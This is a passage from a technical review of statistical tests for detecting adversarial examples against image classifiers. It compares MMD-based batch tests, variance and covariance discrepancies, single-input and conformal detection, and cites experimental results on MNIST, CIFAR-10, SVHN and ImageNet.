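Real adversarial examples also differ from clean inputs more clearly in some statistics than in others. Zhou and colleagues computed the MMD from the reference set and the variance of the features for batches of clean and adversarial images. The variances were clearly separate, while the MMD values largely overlapped. Their explanation was that MMD compares the means of the embedded features and is insensitive to their spread.

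That explanation needs a qualification, because a change in spread does affect MMD. For a Gaussian kernel, the variance they used equals 1 − ‖μ‖², where μ is the mean embedding. If two distributions differ in this variance, their mean embeddings have different lengths and so cannot be equal. When both statistics use the same kernel, the MMD must be at least half the difference in variance. The effect may still be too small to stand out from the random variation in a batch.

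### The border pixels of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner appear to contradict the claim that adversarial examples must differ from clean ones. After testing ten detectors, they concluded that there are "no known intrinsic properties that differentiate adversarial examples from regular images".

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a detector based on principal component analysis, which replaces an image's pixel values with new coordinates, called components, each a weighted sum of the pixels. The first component follows the direction in which the training images vary most, the second follows the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. An MNIST digit has 28 by 28 pixels, so it has 784 components. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that adversarial examples had unusually large values on the late components, along which clean images hardly vary.

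Carlini and Wagner reproduced the finding. They used their own attack to search for the nearest adversarial example to each test image, then calculated the average absolute size of each component separately for the clean and adversarial images. The averages were the same for the early components but differed substantially for the late ones. The detector worked as long as the attacker did not try to evade it.

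This happened because MNIST's makers centred each digit on a larger grid, which left the pixels around the border almost always exactly zero. The late components consist mostly of these border pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. The attack was not designed to keep the border pixels at zero, and it gave many of them slightly positive values. These changes were tiny, but they stood out because the border pixels hardly vary in clean images.

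Carlini and Wagner then ran the same comparison on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the whole frame, and found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

Even on MNIST, the attack did not depend on the border. When Carlini and Wagner restricted it to changing the early components, the detector missed the resulting adversarial examples. They also removed the late components from every image before it reached a convolutional network, the standard type of image classifier. This did not make the network harder to fool, as it should have if adversarial examples needed the late components.

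Something similar happens in DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that Grosse and colleagues used alongside MNIST. DREBIN describes each app by a long list of features, each marked present (1) or absent (0). FGSM adds fractions to these numbers, producing values such as 0.6 that no real app has. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that this makes such attacks straightforward to detect. An attack that only switches features on or off produces no fractional values.

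### Different in which feature?

The two claims are compatible because they concern different measurements. The total variation bound covers every possible measurement, including whether the classifier is wrong, which the defender cannot check. Carlini and Wagner considered measurements that a detector can make, and asked whether an attacker can remove the difference in them without spoiling the attack.

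Both claims can be true of the same images. Suppose an attacker fools the 99.4% accurate MNIST network every time without changing the border pixels. Those pixels are as blank in the adversarial examples as in the clean digits, so a test on them alone cannot tell the two apart. The total variation distance between the full images is still at least 0.994, because the network classifies 99.4% of the clean images correctly and none of the adversarial ones.

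Being misclassified is an intrinsic property of successful adversarial examples only by definition. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten particular detectors, and their conclusion is about what researchers had found by 2017. They did not prove that adversarial examples have no other intrinsic property.

Grosse and colleagues wrote that in theory an attacker cannot mislead a statistical test, because adversarial examples always deviate from the expected distribution. This is correct given a characteristic kernel and unlimited data. They added that the test might need an infinite number of inputs. A defender with a batch of 50 inputs has to choose a feature in which the difference is large, usually before knowing what the attack will be.

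## What the tests have detected and missed

Most experiments begin with the easiest case for the defender, in which the attacker ignores the test and the query batch is either all clean or all adversarial. Results have varied widely even in this case. In 2017, a test that had detected batches of 50 altered digits missed 10,000 altered photographs. More recent tests can work with ten photographs, mainly because they compare the classifier's features instead of pixels.

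### Digits, apps and blood samples

Grosse and colleagues applied a Gaussian kernel to the raw inputs and tested at a 5% significance level. They used three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), DREBIN (Android apps, each reduced to 955 features), and MicroRNA (3,966 blood serum samples with five measurements each).

The experiments also covered three attacks besides FGSM. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes one input value at a time, each time choosing the one that does most to produce the wrong label. The second attack targets support vector machines, which separate classes with a flat boundary, and moves the input straight across that boundary. The third targets decision trees, which label an input by checking its values one after another. It changes whichever value sends the input down a branch with a different label, which on MNIST means changing about one pixel.

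Before running any tests, they measured the MMD between the training digits and sets of 1,000 altered digits:

| Change to the digits | MMD |
|---|---|
| None | 0.105 |
| Decision-tree attack (about 1 pixel) | 0.100 |
| JSMA (about 20 pixels) | 0.140 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 |
| Support vector machine attack, ε = 0.25 | 0.524 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 |

The budgets are fractions of the pixel range, so a budget of 0.275 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 70 of the 255 brightness levels. That is almost nine times the 8/255 that researchers often use for colour photographs. Although these attacks made large changes, a harmless blur raised the MMD more than they did, to 1.021.

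For the test itself, Grosse's team ran 200 trials at each batch size and counted an attack as "confidently detected" only if the test flagged all 200 batches. This is a strict standard. A test with a power of 98% would meet it less than one time in fifty. The smallest batches that met it were:

| Data | FGSM | JSMA | Support vector machine attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | More than 500 |
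| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | Not tested | 50 |

The test flagged about 5% of clean batches, as it should.

The batch size needed to detect an attack depends on how much of each input the attack changes. JSMA altered three of the five measurements in a blood sample, and ten samples were enough to detect it. On MNIST it altered about 2% of the pixels, and the test needed 100 digits. The decision-tree attack altered one pixel in 784, and the test missed it even with 500 digits.

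That failure is a real example of a kernel on pixels barely detecting a large difference. The decision tree classified 67.4% of clean digits correctly, so if the attack always succeeded, the total variation distance between clean and adversarial digits was at least 0.67. Yet their MMD was no larger than that between two sets of clean digits.

Grosse and colleagues then tested each class separately. Pictures of a 3 vary less than pictures of all ten digits, so a small change should stand out more. Testing by class reduced the batch size needed to detect FGSM from 50 to 10 on the apps and the blood samples. On MNIST, it reduced the batch size needed for JSMA from 100 to 50 and made the decision-tree attack detectable with 50 digits.

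The inputs can be grouped by their original class or by the class that the classifier assigned to them, but a defender knows only the assigned class. In Grosse and colleagues' table, grouping by the original class needed fewer inputs wherever the two results differ, although they write that grouping by the assigned class worked better. With the assigned class, the test still needed 100 digits to detect JSMA and missed the decision-tree attack on MNIST. If the table is right, some of the improvement came from information that a defender does not have.

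### A smaller perturbation

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with adversarial examples from their own minimal-change attack. The test did not flag a batch of 100 adversarial digits. On CIFAR-10, it did not flag even a batch of 10,000 adversarial photographs, one for every image in the test set.

The size of the perturbations explains much of this. FGSM with a budget of 0.275 can move a digit by a straight-line distance of up to 0.275 × √784 = 7.7. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average distance of 2.05 to fool an undefended MNIST network and only 0.169 to fool their CIFAR-10 network.

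A change of 0.169 barely affects a Gaussian kernel on pixels, because the kernel depends on the squared distance between two images. If the perturbation is unrelated to the difference between the two images, it adds about 0.169², or 0.03, to that squared distance. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range, so the squared distance between two unrelated photographs averages roughly 2 × 3,072 × 0.25² = 384. The attack changes this by less than one part in 10,000.

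The CIFAR-10 experiment has one possible flaw. Carlini and Wagner do not say which clean images they compared with the 10,000 adversarial ones. If they used the originals, every adversarial image had a near-copy in the other sample. Samples matched this way resemble each other more than independent samples would, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Grosse's team had avoided this problem by drawing at random from 60,000 digits, so an image and its altered copy were rarely both drawn.

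Carlini and Wagner called MMD one of the most powerful tests for high-dimensional data, but concluded that "without significant modification, statistical tests will not be able to detect adversarial examples". The qualification mattered because their experiment showed that one kernel on raw pixels was too weak, and later researchers kept MMD but changed the kernel.

### A kernel that uses the classifier's features

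In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, the first version of their 2021 paper, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with five attacks. They used random subsets of the images, which makes matched pairs rare, but the Gaussian kernel on pixels still failed.

They blamed its low power on the kernel's uniform treatment of distances and on earlier researchers' failure to tune its bandwidth.

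Their own test, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), compares what the classifier computes from the images. They measured the MMD between clean and adversarial images at nine layers of a network and found the largest differences in the last three. In the published version of the test, the features come from the second-to-last layer. Call these features h(x). The kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − λ)·r(x, y) + λ]·u(x, y)

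where r(x, y) is a Gaussian kernel on the features h(x) and h(y), u(x, y) is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Two images count as similar if the classifier computes similar features from them. The pixel kernel and the constant λ keep the whole kernel characteristic, as in the deep kernel of Liu and colleagues. The 2020 version was more complicated. It averaged the similarities from the last three layers and mixed in a second network, which the defender trained for the test.

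The test then works as follows:

1. Split the reference set and the query batch into a training part and a test part.
2. Run the images through the classifier and record their features.
3. On the training part, adjust λ and the bandwidths to maximise MMD²/s, the criterion for test power.
4. Keep the resulting kernel fixed, compute MMD² on the test part, and compare it with the values from the wild bootstrap.

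The third step needs an estimate of s, the random variation in MMD². Pair up the images in the two samples, so that xᵢ is a clean image and yᵢ a query, and for any two pairs let

H(i, j) = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ)

The estimate of MMD² is the average of H over all i ≠ j. Averaging over j alone gives the contribution of pair i, and s² is approximately four times the variance of these contributions. Maximising MMD²/s therefore favours a kernel that shows the difference in most pairs over one that shows it strongly in a few.

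Training the kernel requires no labels or knowledge of the attack, because it uses the suspicious queries themselves, but it does require many of them. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues trained the kernel on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images, tested it on 100 random subsets of the remaining images, and repeated the whole process 30 times. A defender would have to collect hundreds of suspicious images before the test could begin, whereas Grosse's test used the first 50 directly.

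Most of their CIFAR-10 results appear only as graphs, but the appendix gives figures for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. These are the powers against PGD at a significance level of 5%:

| Test | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 22/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel on pixels | 2.4% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| Gaussian kernel on pixels, tuned bandwidth | 1.9% | 2.5% | 20.7% |
| Classifier test, mean score | 50.1% | 90.8% | 100% |
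| Deep kernel on pixels | 96.7% | 97.7% | 100% |
| SAMMD | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the test with a Gaussian kernel flagged adversarial batches no more often than it was allowed to flag clean ones. Tuning the kernel's bandwidth did not help at this size, so the failure was due to the kernel's form and not just its bandwidth.

The table also suggests that the classifier's features were not essential on SVHN, since a deep kernel trained on pixels had an average power of 98.9% over all eight budgets, compared with 99.2% for SAMMD. Most of the improvement over the Gaussian kernel seems to have come from training a flexible kernel on the suspect images. On CIFAR-10, SAMMD did best in most comparisons, but the deep kernel sometimes did slightly better at the smallest budgets. Gao and colleagues attribute this to low-budget attacks changing the classifier's features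 less.

Both trained kernels have a power of 96.7% at 8/255, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. Thirty runs would give these figures if 29 detected every batch and one detected none. If the researchers repeated the SVHN experiment 30 times too, the training probably failed completely once, leaving the defender with no useful test in that run.

The smallest perturbation budget in the SAMMD experiments was 8/255, so the results don't show how well the test detects smaller perturbations. They also don't show how well it works when a defender has only a few dozen queries.

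### Comparing the spread of the features

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues found that SAMMD loses much of its power on small batches. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, its power fell from 83% with 50 images to 29% with ten. They attribute this to MMD's insensitivity to the spread of the features. Their test, Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection (USAD), replaces MMD on the features with two other statistics.

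The variance discrepancy (VD) compares the spread of the features in the two samples. With a Gaussian kernel on the features, let A be the average similarity between two reference images, B the average similarity between two queries, and C the average similarity between a reference image and a query. The variance of each sample is 1 minus its average internal similarity, so

VD = ((1 − A) − (1 − B))² = (A − B)²

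while MMD² = A + B − 2C. The two statistics thus use some of the same averages, but VD ignores C.

If an attack moved the features of every image by the same distance in the same direction, the distances within each sample would not change, so A would equal B and VD would be zero. MMD would detect the shift because C would fall. But if the adversarial features have roughly the same centre as the clean ones and are more scattered, the difference between A and B may be distinguishable from noise well before MMD² is. The higher variance that Zhou and colleagues measured in adversarial examples fits the loss of class structure that Gao and colleagues saw, since images outside a tight cluster have fewer close neighbours.

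The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures how much the features of each image change when someone adds a little random noise to it. Adversarial examples often lie near the boundary between two labels, where the features may be less stable. The procedure has three steps:

1. Make 200 noisy copies of each image. The noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation of 1/255.
2. Record the features of every copy, and compute their covariance matrix Σₓ. This matrix describes how far the features of image x vary and which features vary together.
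3. Compute MMD² between the covariance matrices of the reference images and those of the queries.

So PCD is still an MMD, but each "input" to the kernel is now a matrix. One version of the kernel is

k(Σₓ, Σ_y) = exp(−‖Σₓ − Σ_y‖² / b²)

where the norm adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices and b is a bandwidth. PCD costs more than VD, because a batch of 50 queries needs 10,000 passes through the classifier.

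The two statistics have different scales and may be correlated, so adding them together directly would make little sense. USAD first computes both for many pairs of clean batches and estimates their covariance matrix W. If T is the vector (VD, PCD) for the real batch, the combined statistic is TᵀW⁻¹T. When VD and PCD are uncorrelated, this equals

(VD / s₁)² + (PCD / s₂)²

where s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations on clean data. When they are correlated, the formula discounts the information they share. A permutation test then sets the threshold for the combined statistic, with W held fixed.

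USAD needs no training on the queries, so it can use the whole batch for the test. Zhou and colleagues prove that its power approaches 1 as the sample size grows, provided that the attack changes the variance or the mean embedding of the covariance matrices. The guarantee does not cover attacks that only shift the features. The researchers also tried adding MMD as a third statistic, which would extend the guarantee to such attacks, but found that it did not necessarily raise the power on batches of realistic size.

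### Batches of ten

Zhou and colleagues compared USAD with several versions of MMD. One of these was MMD-DUAL, which some of the same researchers published in 2025. It learns several different kernels and combines their results in a way that allows for correlations. The table gives the power against PGD with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 classifier and a significance level of 5%:

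| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 83.2% |
| MMDAgg | 34.2% | 47.6% | 91.2% |
| PCD alone | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| MMD-FUSE | 52.4% | 89.2% | 100% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% |
| VD alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% |

VD alone detected every batch, so the combination could not improve detection in this setting. VD is also the simplest of these statistics and took 0.016 seconds per test, compared with 0.024 for SAMMD.

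The table supports the claim that measuring spread is useful, but it is weaker evidence that MMD is the wrong tool. With ten images, MMD-DUAL reached a power of 75%, two and a half times that of SAMMD, so much of SAMMD's weakness on small batches must come from its kernel. The comparison may also understate what the rival methods can do. Zhou and colleagues limited MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL to two kernels each, to match the two statistics in USAD, although the main purpose of these methods is to combine more kernels.

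Some figures in the paper disagree. SAMMD's power against PGD with 50 images is 83.2% in one table and 56.2% in another, for what appears to be the same classifier, dataset and budget. For MMD-FUSE, the figures are 100% and 90.8%. The reported standard errors are at most about two percentage points, so chance variation between batches does not explain the gaps. The ranking of the older tests is therefore uncertain, but VD's advantage over them with ten images is too large for discrepancies of this size to reverse.

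### Smaller budgets and other classifiers

With 50 images and a budget of at least 4/255, USAD had a power of at least 96% against all five attacks, both on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, with the deeper network ResNet-50. Its power was often much lower at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 |
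|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 29.8% | 100% | 74.8% | 99.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 21.9% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 63.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 52.8% | 85.0% | 64.0% | 98.0% |
| FGSM | 81.0% | 84.2% | 13.5% | 31.2% |
| PGD | 66.3% | 92.5% | 21.7% | 81.3% |

The basic iterative method is PGD without the random starting point. Zhou and colleagues kept only adversarial examples that had fooled the classifier, so failed attacks do not explain the low figures. A change of one brightness level per pixel value can produce a wrong label and still leave a batch of 50 hard to detect.

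FGSM was the hardest attack to detect on ImageNet, although its perturbations are crude and cover the whole image. This may be because FGSM takes a single step, so a successful example may land only just past the boundary between two labels. Iterative attacks keep raising the loss after the label has changed, which could push the features much further from those of clean images. If so, a perturbation that is easy to see in the pixels may still be hard to detect from the features.

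The small standard errors on the ImageNet figures also understate their uncertainty. Each figure is an average over 1,000 batches, but all the batches come from the same 500 adversarial images. A different 500 photographs might give a somewhat different power.

The classifier matters as much as the budget. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) in place of ResNet-50, USAD detected every batch from all five attacks even at 1/255. On CIFAR-10, with the wider network WideResNet-28 in place of ResNet-18, the results at 4/255 were worse:

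| Attack on WideResNet-28 | VD alone | PCD alone | USAD | MMD-DUAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Basic iterative method | 73.7% | 61.3% | 86.0% | 52.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48.4% | 91.0% | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 97.8% |
| PGD | 32.1% | 93.7% | 95.9% | 88.2% |

VD detected every batch of ten PGD examples on ResNet-18 but missed two thirds of the batches of 50 on WideResNet-28. Evidently, an attack changes the spread of the features more in some networks than in others. PCD made up for most of this loss, which is a much better argument for combining the two statistics than the results on ResNet-18. The combination clearly outperformed either statistic alone against the basic iterative method.

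An attacker may also build adversarial examples on one network and use them against another. Zhou and colleagues tried this with examples built on two WideResNets and a Swin Transformer, while the defender tested the features of a ResNet-18. USAD detected every batch of 50 at a budget of 4/255. SAMMD's power against AutoAttack, however, fell from 99.5% when the attacker and defender used the same network to between 36% and 40% with the three others.

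These results do not fully resolve the failure that Carlini and Wagner reported in 2017. Zhou and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with a fixed budget and five steps, whereas the original runs a long search for the smallest change that fools the network. In their experiments with straight-line (L2) distance, which come closest to the original setting, USAD detected nearly every batch once the budget reached 64/255 (0.25), or about 48/255 (0.19) for AutoAttack and FGSM. The original attack needed an average distance of 0.169 on Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, slightly less than the smallest L2 budget that Zhou and colleagues tried.

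## From a batch to a single input

A batch test can distinguish a hundred adversarial inputs from clean ones with near certainty, even when the same measurement gives almost no information about any one of them. The test averages over the batch, which cancels most of the random variation between inputs and keeps whatever the adversarial ones have in common.

### How averaging strengthens a weak signal

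Suppose a detector gives every input a suspicion score. The scores of clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of adversarial examples follow the same distribution shifted up by 0.3. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of clean inputs but only 9% of adversarial examples. The area under the ROC curve is 0.58, so a random adversarial example outscores a random clean input 58% of the time.

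Averaging scores over a batch of 100 independent inputs, either all clean or all adversarial, makes the two cases easier to distinguish. The gap between the two kinds of batch is still 0.3, but the standard deviation of the average is only 1/√100 = 0.1, so the gap is now three standard deviations instead of 0.3. The threshold for a 5% false alarm rate falls to 0.1645, and an adversarial batch exceeds it 91% of the time. An adversarial batch of 200 inputs exceeds the corresponding threshold over 99% of the time.

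Zhou and colleagues found that the power of MMD on a classifier's features grew similarly, from 59% with 20 adversarial examples to 78% with 50 and 91% with 100.

The calculation assumes the defender knows the mean score of clean inputs exactly. If the defender estimates it from 100 reference inputs, the power with 100 queries drops to 68%, and restoring the power to 91% takes about 10,000 reference inputs. For a single query, the power stays at 9% however large the reference set is, because nearly all the randomness comes from the query itself.

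Averaging also helps much less when the inputs are related. If the scores within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average of 100 scores is 0.33, compared with 0.1 for independent scores. A test that accounts for this correlation has a power of only 23%.

### The best possible single-input detector

How accurate could a detector be if it used the score of one input in the best possible way? Let p and q be the distributions of the score for clean and adversarial inputs, and suppose that half the inputs are adversarial. A detector that flags every score in some set A has an accuracy of

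½·q(A) + ½·(1 − p(A)) = ½ + ½·(q(A) − p(A))

The difference q(A) − p(A) is at most the total variation distance (TV), so the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. In the example, the distance between the score distributions is 0.12 and the best accuracy is 56%, which the detector reaches by flagging every score above 0.15. The distance between the image distributions may be 0.95 or more, but this detector uses only the score.

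The same formula applies to batches, with the distance between whole batches in place of the distance between single scores:

| Inputs in the batch | Total variation distance | Best accuracy | Power at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 56% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 68% | 24% |
| 50 | 0.71 | 86% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 93% | 91% |
| 200 | 0.97 | 98% | 99.5% |

For any two distributions at a distance TV, the distance TVₙ between batches of n independent draws lies between two limits:

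1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2) ≤ TVₙ ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)ⁿ

The upper limit comes from drawing the scores in pairs, one clean and one adversarial. The pairs can be drawn so that the two scores in each are equal with probability 1 − TV. All n pairs then match with probability (1 − TV)ⁿ, in which case the two batches are identical and no test can separate them.

The lower limit uses another measure of overlap, the sum (or integral) of √(p·q) over all possible scores. This overlap is between 1 − TV and √(1 − TV²), and for n independent draws it is raised to the nth power, so if TV is above zero, the overlap between batches shrinks towards zero as n grows. A defender who knew both distributions could then separate large enough batches almost perfectly, even if single inputs were very hard to tell apart.

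If clean scores always lie between 0 and 1 and adversarial scores between 2 and 3, a single score is enough to tell whether an input is adversarial. A batch test would also flag adversarial batches in this case, so a rejected batch is compatible with any single-input accuracy from just above 50% to 100%.

Knowing how small a batch the test can handle narrows this range. Zhou and colleagues' variance discrepancy flagged every batch of ten PGD examples on ResNet-18, at a false alarm rate of 5%. If the images are independent draws, the distance between clean and adversarial batches of ten must be about 0.95 or more, even measured on the classifier's features alone. The upper limit then implies a distance of at least 0.26 for the features of one image, so some single-input detector could reach an accuracy of 63%, though this result doesn't show how to build it. Detecting every batch of 100 at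 the same false alarm rate would guarantee a single-input accuracy of only about 51%.

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, tested both kinds of detector against PGD on CIFAR-10. SAMMD, the batch test that uses the classifier's features, needed at most 60 adversarial examples to flag every batch, and half of those were used to tune its kernel. Four published single-input detectors did much worse. To catch 95% of the adversarial examples, the best of them had to flag 34% of clean inputs, and the worst 83%. On an even mix of clean and adversarial inputs, the best detector would be right about 80% of the time, far above chance, but it would also block a third of ordinary traffic.

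### A batch of one

A defender could simply run the MMD test with a single query. The unbiased estimator needs at least two queries, but the biased one still works. For reference inputs x₁, …, xₙ, one query y and a Gaussian kernel, it gives

MMD² = (1/n²)·Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1 − (2/n)·Σᵢ k(xᵢ, y)

The double sum depends only on the reference set, and the 1 is the similarity of the query to itself, so only the last term changes from one query to another. Apart from a constant factor, the average similarity (1/n)·Σᵢ k(xᵢ, y) is a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian bump on every reference input and adds up the bumps at y to estimate how common inputs like y are. MMD with one query is therefore an outlier score that ranks inputs by how rare they appear to be. Feinman and colleagues built a single-input detector on much the same score, computed from the classifier's features,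 and Carlini and Wagner found a way to evade it.

The permutation test also becomes simple, because there are only n + 1 ways to choose which of the n + 1 pooled images is the query. MMD² is largest when the query is the image with the lowest total similarity to all the others. The p-value is therefore the share of pooled images that are at least as isolated as the real query. It cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs only 19 reference inputs, and a test at the 1% level needs 99.

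A large reference set solves the problem that made four points too few, but it does not give the test power to detect adversarial examples. For the test to flag an adversarial example at the 5% level, the example must be more isolated than about 95% of clean images, and there is no particular reason to expect an attack to make it so. Carlini and Wagner's attack, for example, makes tiny changes that hardly affect how isolated a photograph is in pixel space.

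Some of the newer statistics lose even more information when the batch is a single image. The variance discrepancy compares the spread of two samples, and one image has no spread. The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) retains some information because it describes each image by how its features respond to random noise. For a single image, the biased version of PCD is an outlier score for these responses.

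The usual method of tuning the kernel does not carry over either. It maximises MMD²/s, a criterion derived for two samples of equal size. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) points out that this theory does not apply directly when the sizes differ. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by training on subsamples of equal size, but with one query each subsample would contain a single image.

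Grosse and colleagues tried the kernel test with a single sample in 2017. They also tried Tukey's test, probably the rule that flags values far outside the middle half of the data, and several combinations of thresholds, distances and kernels. Many of these methods could not handle high-dimensional data "with good confidence". The paper gives no figures, so it is unclear how badly the single-sample test did. Grosse and colleagues instead trained the classifier itself to recognise adversarial examples.

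### Conformal p-values

The permutation test on one query belongs to a larger family of methods. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to turn any suspicion score into a test of a single input:

1. Choose a score s, training it if necessary on data set aside for the purpose.
2. Compute the score for n other clean inputs, called the calibration set.
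3. For a new input y, count the calibration inputs with a score at least as high as s(y).
4. Compute the conformal p-value as (1 + count) / (1 + n), and flag y if it is at or below α.

If y is clean and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, for the same reason as in the permutation test. This holds for any score.

The guarantee holds for any score, including a useless one. A detector that scored inputs at random would meet it, and at a 5% level would catch 5% of adversarial examples. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of language models that screen for phishing, notes that conformal calibration "does not improve the score ordering". In the Gaussian example, a calibrated detector would still catch only 9% of adversarial examples. Bates and colleagues explain that calculating power requires assumptions about how outliers are distributed and which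 score the detector uses, which their method deliberately avoids making.

Even the false alarm guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Suppose a defender has 19 calibration inputs and flags any query that scores higher than all of them. The average false alarm rate is 5%. But if none of the 19 comes from the highest-scoring tenth of clean inputs, the threshold is too low and the true rate exceeds 10%. This happens with probability 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, and the defender then uses that threshold for every future query.

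A larger calibration set reduces this risk. Bates and colleagues also offer a correction that raises the p-values enough to make them valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The correction reduces the test's power somewhat.

Testing many inputs separately also requires a stricter level for each test. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 100 queries to at most 5%, a defender can test each query at a level of 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 calibration inputs. In the Gaussian example, each adversarial input then has only a 0.14% chance of being flagged. Even if all 100 queries are adversarial, the chance of flagging at least one is 13%. Averaging the same 100 scores detects the attack 91% of the time, also with a 5% false alarm rate.

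The defender can recover most of this power by combining the p-values. With a large calibration set, the p-values of clean inputs average 0.5 and those of adversarial examples average 0.416, which is one minus the area under the ROC curve. A single p-value has a standard deviation of 0.29, far too large to reveal this gap of 0.084. The average of 100 p-values has a standard deviation of 0.029, and the gap is nearly three times that. Testing this average is equivalent to the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, a classical two-sample test based on ranks.

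The p-values are dependent because they all share one calibration set, and any method of combining them has to account for this. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that when both sets are large and there are three times as many queries as calibration inputs, a Fisher test at a nominal 5% has a false alarm rate of 20.5%.

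### Inputs that look ordinary one at a time

The inputs in a suspicious batch need not look unusual individually. In *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023) simulated an adversary who hides outliers among ordinary data. Each ordinary data point consisted of 100 independent, normally distributed values. The adversary trained a support vector machine on 1,000 such points to separate typical points from unusual ones. To make an outlier, the adversary drew three ordinary points and kept the one closest to the machine's decision boundary.

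Every outlier is therefore drawn from the ordinary distribution, and only the selection makes the group unusual. If a single-input detector flags 5% of ordinary points, the chance that it would flag at least one of the three candidates is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, so it cannot flag the chosen one more often than that, whatever score it uses.

The outliers' scores cluster more tightly than they should. Five of the tests that Magnani and colleagues tried were ineffective at detecting this pattern. A sixth, which estimates the distribution of the outliers' scores from the data, detected it. The experiment used random vectors and no image classifier, so it shows that outliers can be easier to detect as a group than individually, but not how common this is among adversarial examples.

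Their method can also estimate how many outliers a batch contains without identifying them. In principle, it tests every subset of the batch and finds the largest one that passes. If a batch has 100 inputs and the largest passing subset has 80, the estimate is at least 20 outliers. This estimate can be wrong only if the subset of all the clean inputs fails its test, which happens with probability at most α. Shortcuts avoid running all 2¹⁰⁰ tests. On simulated particle collisions, this approach was much more informative than testing each collision separately.

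Kaya and colleagues found a similar gap between group and individual detection with real photographs. They used a feature-matching attack by Sabour and colleagues, which picks a random clean image of the target class as a guide and changes the original image to minimise

‖h(x + δ) − h(g)‖²

where h gives the features at a chosen layer and g is the guide. Each adversarial example ends up with features close to those of a genuine image. Earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues had shown that this attack is effective against single-input detectors.

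Kaya and colleagues ran MMD tests on batches of 100 of these images at each layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. At most layers, the tests flagged over 60% of the batches:

| Layer under attack | Batches flagged at that layer | Average over all layers | Most sensitive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 89% | 100% |
| 5 | 63% | 88% | 100% |
| 8 | 91% | 93% | 100% |
| 11 | 100% | 94% | 100% |
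| 14 | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| 17 | 0% | 79% | 100% |
| All at once | – | 78% | 100% |

The attack made batches undetectable at layers 14 and 17 when it targeted those layers. Layer 17 is the last before the output, so a defender who tested only the usual features would have missed the attack. Tests at some other layer always detected it, but a defender who tests many layers must use a stricter significance level at each one.

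Matching features at one layer did not make them match at the others, because images that are close at one layer may be far apart at another. Kaya and colleagues compared the distances between images of ships and horses at different layers. These distances had a rank correlation of 0.77 between layers 2 and 5, but only 0.16 between layers 2 and 14. The attack gives each image a single guide, and the image's features cannot easily stay close to that guide's at every layer.

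The batch tests also succeeded at layers 8 and 11 when the attack targeted those layers directly. Perhaps the altered images didn't quite match their guides, and the errors were similar across images. A small error would be hard to notice in one image, since clean images differ from one another by much more, but averaging over many images doesn't remove an error they share.

### Ranking the inputs in a flagged batch

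A batch test can at least suggest which inputs to inspect first. Zhou and colleagues show how to split the two statistics in USAD, their combined test, into a contribution from each query. For the variance discrepancy, let A and B again be the average similarities within the reference set and within the batch, and let bⱼ be the average similarity of query j to the other queries. In a batch of m queries, the contribution of query j is

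(B − A)·(bⱼ − A) / m

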